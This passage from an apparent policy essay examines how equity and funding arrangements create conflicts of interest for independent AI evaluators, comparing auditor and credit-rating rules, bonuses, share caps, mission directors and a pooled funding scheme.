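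In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter that sets stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside labs. More than a hundred people signed it. The letter rules out evaluators that a frontier lab owns or governs, evaluators that have "other significant commercial business" with labs, and payment that depends on findings. It also calls for funding that would continue even if a lab disliked the results.

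The condition about other business could affect Apollo. It plans to sell its monitoring tools first to leading developers or users of AI agents, which could include labs it evaluates. A large sale to OpenAI would seem to break the condition, while a fee for the evaluation itself would not. Accenture is in a harder position because it is a major user of Anthropic's coding tool. In its own statement, Anthropic goes beyond a ban on lab shares and also expects evaluators not to depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that earned 40% of its revenue from Anthropic would have trouble meeting that expectation.

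Neither the standard nor the letter limits how many shares an evaluator's staff may own in their own employer.

### Auditors and credit rating agencies

Auditors have the same basic problem as evaluators, because the company they inspect pays them. The general test of auditor independence in Rule 2-01 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement. METR asks its staff nearly the same question, but about a reasonable outsider instead of an investor.

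Under the rule, the accounting firm, the people who work on the audit or can influence it, and their spouses and dependents may not own even one share in the client. But auditors may own their own firm, and partners normally do. They share its profits, so a partner who loses a large client earns less.

Rule 2-01 deals with this by restricting the relationship between firm and client. A client may not invest in its auditor. The auditor may not charge a fee that depends on the result, and it is barred from selling the client many kinds of consulting. Except at some small firms, it also may not reward the partners on an audit for selling that client other services. A former employee of the client may not help audit the period when they worked there. This last restriction is a more useful model for METR than a 48-month ban, since it would let a former OpenAI employee examine models that OpenAI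 trained after they left.

The accountants' professional code also requires an auditor who is discussing a job with a client to tell the firm and leave the audit until the talks end. Under that rule, the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic would have had to step aside.

SEC Rule 17g-5 bars a credit rating agency from rating a company if the agency, an analyst who worked on the rating or the person who approves it directly owns the company's securities. Analysts may not take part in fee discussions, and people who sell the agency's services may not help decide ratings. As with auditors, staff may own shares in their employer, and Moody's has paid many of its employees partly in stock.

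The rule also bars an agency from issuing a rating for a client that paid it 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. The hypothetical evaluator that earns $4 million of its $10 million in revenue from one lab would far exceed this limit. If it cut the lab's fees to just under $1 million and replaced the rest with revenue from other customers, losing the lab would cost a researcher with a 0.5% stake at most $75,000 instead of $300,000, and a founder with 15% at most $2.25 million instead of $9 million.

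A small evaluator would struggle to meet the limit if labs were its only customers. Even if each of the seven main AI developers named in Transluce's policy paid just under 10% of the evaluator's revenue, about 30% would have to come from elsewhere. The SEC has granted temporary exemptions to small rating agencies with the same difficulty. Selling monitoring tools to ordinary companies would help Apollo meet the limit, but investors' hopes for those tools also give its shares their value.

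| Rules | Shares in the organization examined | Shares in the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Recusal of anyone with a financial interest | No investment from organizations it evaluates, and no published rule on staff shares |
| METR | Mitigation where possible, otherwise disclosure | None exist |
| Transluce | Recusal for significant interests, including a spouse's or dependent's | None exist |
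| AEF-1 | Disclosure | No control by the lab under evaluation, and disclosure of competitors' stakes |
| SEC Rule 2-01 (auditors) | Banned for the firm, the audit team and their immediate families | Clients may not invest, but partners may own the firm |
| SEC Rule 17g-5 (rating agencies) | Banned for the agency and the analysts who decide the rating | Staff may own shares, but no client may supply 10% of revenue |

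The SEC also enforces the American rules by refusing to accept accounts audited by a firm that isn't independent, so companies have a strong reason to choose an auditor that is. Gyges is probably right that some METR staff would fail an accountant's independence test on Anthropic, but the only consequence for METR would be losing some readers' confidence.

### Cash salaries and bonuses

A higher salary closes the pay gap dollar for dollar, and the employee has no shares to protect. But paying ten researchers the example lab's $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, plus a little for the tax on very high nonprofit pay.

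Cash bonuses can also vest. An evaluator could promise a recruit $400,000 on top of her salary, in four yearly payments, if she stays. The contract should make the remaining payments due if the evaluator dismisses her for lack of money. Otherwise the bonus would create a new conflict of interest, because she could lose $300,000 after the first year if a lab disliked a report and cancelled its contract with the evaluator. A reserve in a separate account would make the promise believable and meet part of the forum's demand for funding that continues even if a lab is displeased.

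Capped bonuses, such as the $150,000 bonus in the earlier example, are cheaper because the evaluator pays them only in some cases. The hard part is choosing what to reward, since a bonus for revenue would have the same problem as shares, and a bonus for finding dangerous behavior would encourage staff to exaggerate.

Rewarding accuracy is more promising, as in the Gujarat experiment, where researchers paid auditors more for readings that matched repeat measurements. Suppose a second team repeats one evaluation in five and notices half of the cases in which the first team was too lenient. A lenient report then has a 10% chance of being caught. If the researcher would lose her $150,000 bonus when caught, her expected loss is $15,000.

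That $15,000 isn't enough to offset a 0.5% stake in the evaluator. In the earlier example, a harsh report cost the holder of that stake $60,000 on average, so the chance of exposure would have to be 40%. But $15,000 could be enough for someone with no shares. If an unwelcome report has a 20% chance of losing the lab, and losing it means dismissing 40% of the staff, she has an 8% chance of losing her job. If unemployment would cost her $50,000, she loses $4,000 on average. An accuracy bonus therefore works better when it replaces shares than when it is meant to offset them.

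Since two competent teams can disagree about a model, researchers would sometimes lose bonuses through bad luck. They might choose easy tests that a second team would almost certainly reproduce.

### Cash awards that follow the company's value

Some private companies promise employees cash payments that rise with the company's value. The usual form is a stock appreciation right, which pays the increase in the value of a share over a set period. An employee with 50,000 of these rights at a starting value of $4 would receive $200,000 if an outside valuer put the shares at $8. She would never own a share or have a vote, and would not need to find a buyer.

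UL Solutions, a large company that tests and certifies products for safety, is probably the closest precedent. A nonprofit owned all of it until the company listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. Before then, the company appears to have given senior staff stock appreciation rights that paid out in cash, which rewarded them for its growth while the nonprofit remained its only owner. An AI safety nonprofit that owned a company could do the same.

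Unlike ordinary shares, these awards cost a company cash, which is a drawback for a small evaluator. If ten researchers each held 50,000 rights and the value of the shares doubled, the evaluator would owe them $2 million. A higher valuation doesn't bring in money by itself, so the evaluator might have to ask investors for the cash.

The awards also don't remove the conflict, because any award that grows with the value of the whole business will shrink when a big client leaves. In the example where losing one lab cut an evaluator's value from $150 million to $90 million, each of its 10 million shares fell from $15 to $9. An employee with 50,000 shares lost $300,000, or 40% of their value. Someone with 50,000 rights with a starting value of $4 each would also lose $300,000, which is 55% of her gain.

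UL could accept this because it has tens of thousands of customers, and few employees had reason to care whether one of them took offence. When an evaluator has only four clients, its employees have more reason to worry about offending one.

### Caps on what shares can earn

OpenAI originally capped returns on its shares partly so that investors and staff would care less about profit. The legal scholar Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that such caps work. Large technology companies often invest in AI start-ups to get early access to technology or to win customers for their other products, so a cap on financial returns hardly affects them. Other shareholders can profit through separate business deals with the start-up.

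Weiss also argues that a cap makes shareholders more cautious about money. Someone who has reached the cap gains nothing if the company grows but can still lose if it shrinks. They therefore have less reason to give up income now for a later reward, even when they would be giving it up for stricter safety standards. Start-ups also compete for staff by offering the chance of a very large gain, and a cap weakens that offer.

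Weiss writes about companies that develop AI, but the arguments apply fairly well to evaluators. A lab would hardly buy a stake in an evaluator for the dividends. An evaluator's reputation is also a long-term asset, and a shareholder at the cap might be too quick to trade it for a safe contract.

Another problem with caps at a small company is that they apply only after the company has done well. The next table uses the earlier grant, worth $200,000 at the start and about $41,000 a year on average without a cap. The last column shows the paper loss for a researcher who still owns 0.5% when the evaluator's value falls from $150 million to $90 million.

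| Cap, as a multiple of the grant's starting value | Average value of the grant per year | Loss if the lab leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $41,000 | $300,000 |
| 10 times | $34,000 | $300,000 |
| 5 times | $22,000 | $300,000 |
| 3 times | $17,000 | $150,000 |
| 2 times | $14,000 | None |

A cap of five times the starting value removes almost half of what the grant is worth to a recruit. It does nothing to reduce the conflict of interest, because her shares are worth $750,000, which is below the $1 million cap. A cap low enough to reduce the conflict leaves $14,000 a year, less than 3% of the example lab's offer.

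Capping the founders would make more sense. Suppose a founder with 15% could never receive more than $5 million. Without the cap, the stake would fall from $22.5 million to $13.5 million if the lab left. With it, the founder would receive $5 million in either case, so the person who signs the contracts and approves the reports would no longer face a paper loss of $9 million. Researchers' shares would keep their full value as a recruiting tool. Founders would have to agree to the cap, however, and investors may not want to back a founder whose reward has stopped growing.

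### A nonprofit for evaluations and a company for products

An organization could keep its evaluations in a nonprofit and put its products into a separate company that issues shares. Ought and Elicit divided their work in roughly this way when Elicit left to become a company. American accounting firms that take private equity money are split similarly. Accountants still own the firm that performs audits, while the investors buy into a separate company that does tax and consulting work.

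This solves the recruiting problem only for the company's staff. Safety organizations say they struggle to hire evaluators, and those at the nonprofit would still have no equity. If the company gave them shares too, the conflict would return to the extent that labs bought its products. If the company were worth $150 million and one lab provided 10% of its revenue, a researcher with 0.5% of the shares would have about $75,000 at stake. The nonprofit would also have an interest in the company's success if it kept some of the shares to fund its work.

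Apollo has chosen a weaker form of separation. It describes a separate product arm within the organization, which can stop salespeople from interfering with evaluations. But both groups work for one company, and its shares gain value when either group succeeds. Transluce keeps its product, Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave, inside the nonprofit, so it has no shares to offer anyone, including the engineers who build Docent.

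### Apollo's mission directors

When Apollo became a company, it reserved some board seats for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the company's mission ahead of other considerations. One of the three current seats is a mission seat, and there will be two if the board grows to six. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result.

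Kokotajlo's history suggests that he would resist pressure, but he has one vote in three. On a six-seat board, the mission directors would have two votes, still a third. Unless Apollo has given them a veto, the other directors can outvote them on any question, including a sale to a lab. Apollo has said it is working on further safeguards. For comparison, American law requires at least half of a credit rating agency's directors to be independent and forbids linking their pay to the agency's business results.

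More votes might not be enough either. Weiss argues that directors who represent the public interest often have less power than their formal rights suggest, because investors, founders and business partners control the money, computing or knowledge the company needs. Outside directors also know less about the technology than insiders do, so they may miss a danger they would be free to act on.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board exercised its legal right to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Shares played a part, since staff were waiting for a planned sale of their shares that would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many of them surely had other reasons to support Altman, but directors who oppose their staff on a question of safety can expect more resistance when the staff have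 a lot of money at stake.

Mission directors are also too far from the work to correct most bias, because few decisions about tests or wording reach a board. They could do more good with a few specific powers, such as approving any sale to a lab and hearing complaints from staff who believe a manager softened their report. Having mission directors would not improve pay, although it may make some recruits who distrust shares more willing to join.

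### Payment from a common pool

A common pool would change who pays the evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes that frontier labs pay into an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body the labs set up, would bring its founding members together and provide the first money. According to the plan, the labs should be involved because donations have been too small and unpredictable to support enough evaluators.

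The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. It objects that safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from evaluators they have selected. A fund that collected the money but let each lab pick its evaluator would solve only half of that problem.

A well-designed pool would make shares in evaluators much less dangerous. If the pool assigned work without considering whether a lab had liked the last report, a harsh report would no longer put a $4 million contract at risk. The researcher's average loss of $60,000 would mostly disappear, even though she still owned her 0.5%. She would want to please the pool's managers instead, which is an improvement only if they care about accuracy. Managers who answered to the labs might favor evaluators that were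 lenient with every lab.

A pool would remove only some of the pressure. Labs would still control access unless a law or contract required them to provide it. They could also buy the evaluator or hire its staff, so the rules about takeovers and job talks would still be necessary.

A pool could also pay enough to change who applies. An extra $500,000 a year for 45 evaluators would cost $22.5 million, around a ninth of what Anthropic expects to invest each year in its arrangement with Accenture. The labs could afford to close much of the pay gap in cash. They have not agreed to do so through a fund that none of them controls, but Congress or a state legislature could require them to pay into one.

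| Scheme | Gain in hiring | Remaining conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cash salaries | A dollar of the gap for each dollar raised | Reliance on donors or on fees from labs |
| Capped bonuses | Perhaps up to $150,000 a year per person | Small if they reward accuracy, large if they reward revenue |
| Cash awards tied to the company's value | About $31,000 a year in the example | The same as with shares |
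| Shares capped at twice their starting value | About $14,000 a year in the example | Full conflict until the shares reach the cap, then little |
| Cap on founders' shares only | About $41,000 a year for researchers in the example | Researchers' own smaller stakes |
| Nonprofit evaluator and separate product company | Equity for product staff, none for evaluators | Labs as customers of the company |
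| Mission directors | None directly | Most choices about tests and wording |
| Common pool or public body | Could match $500,000 a year if labs had to pay | Labs' influence over the pool, access, takeovers and job offers |
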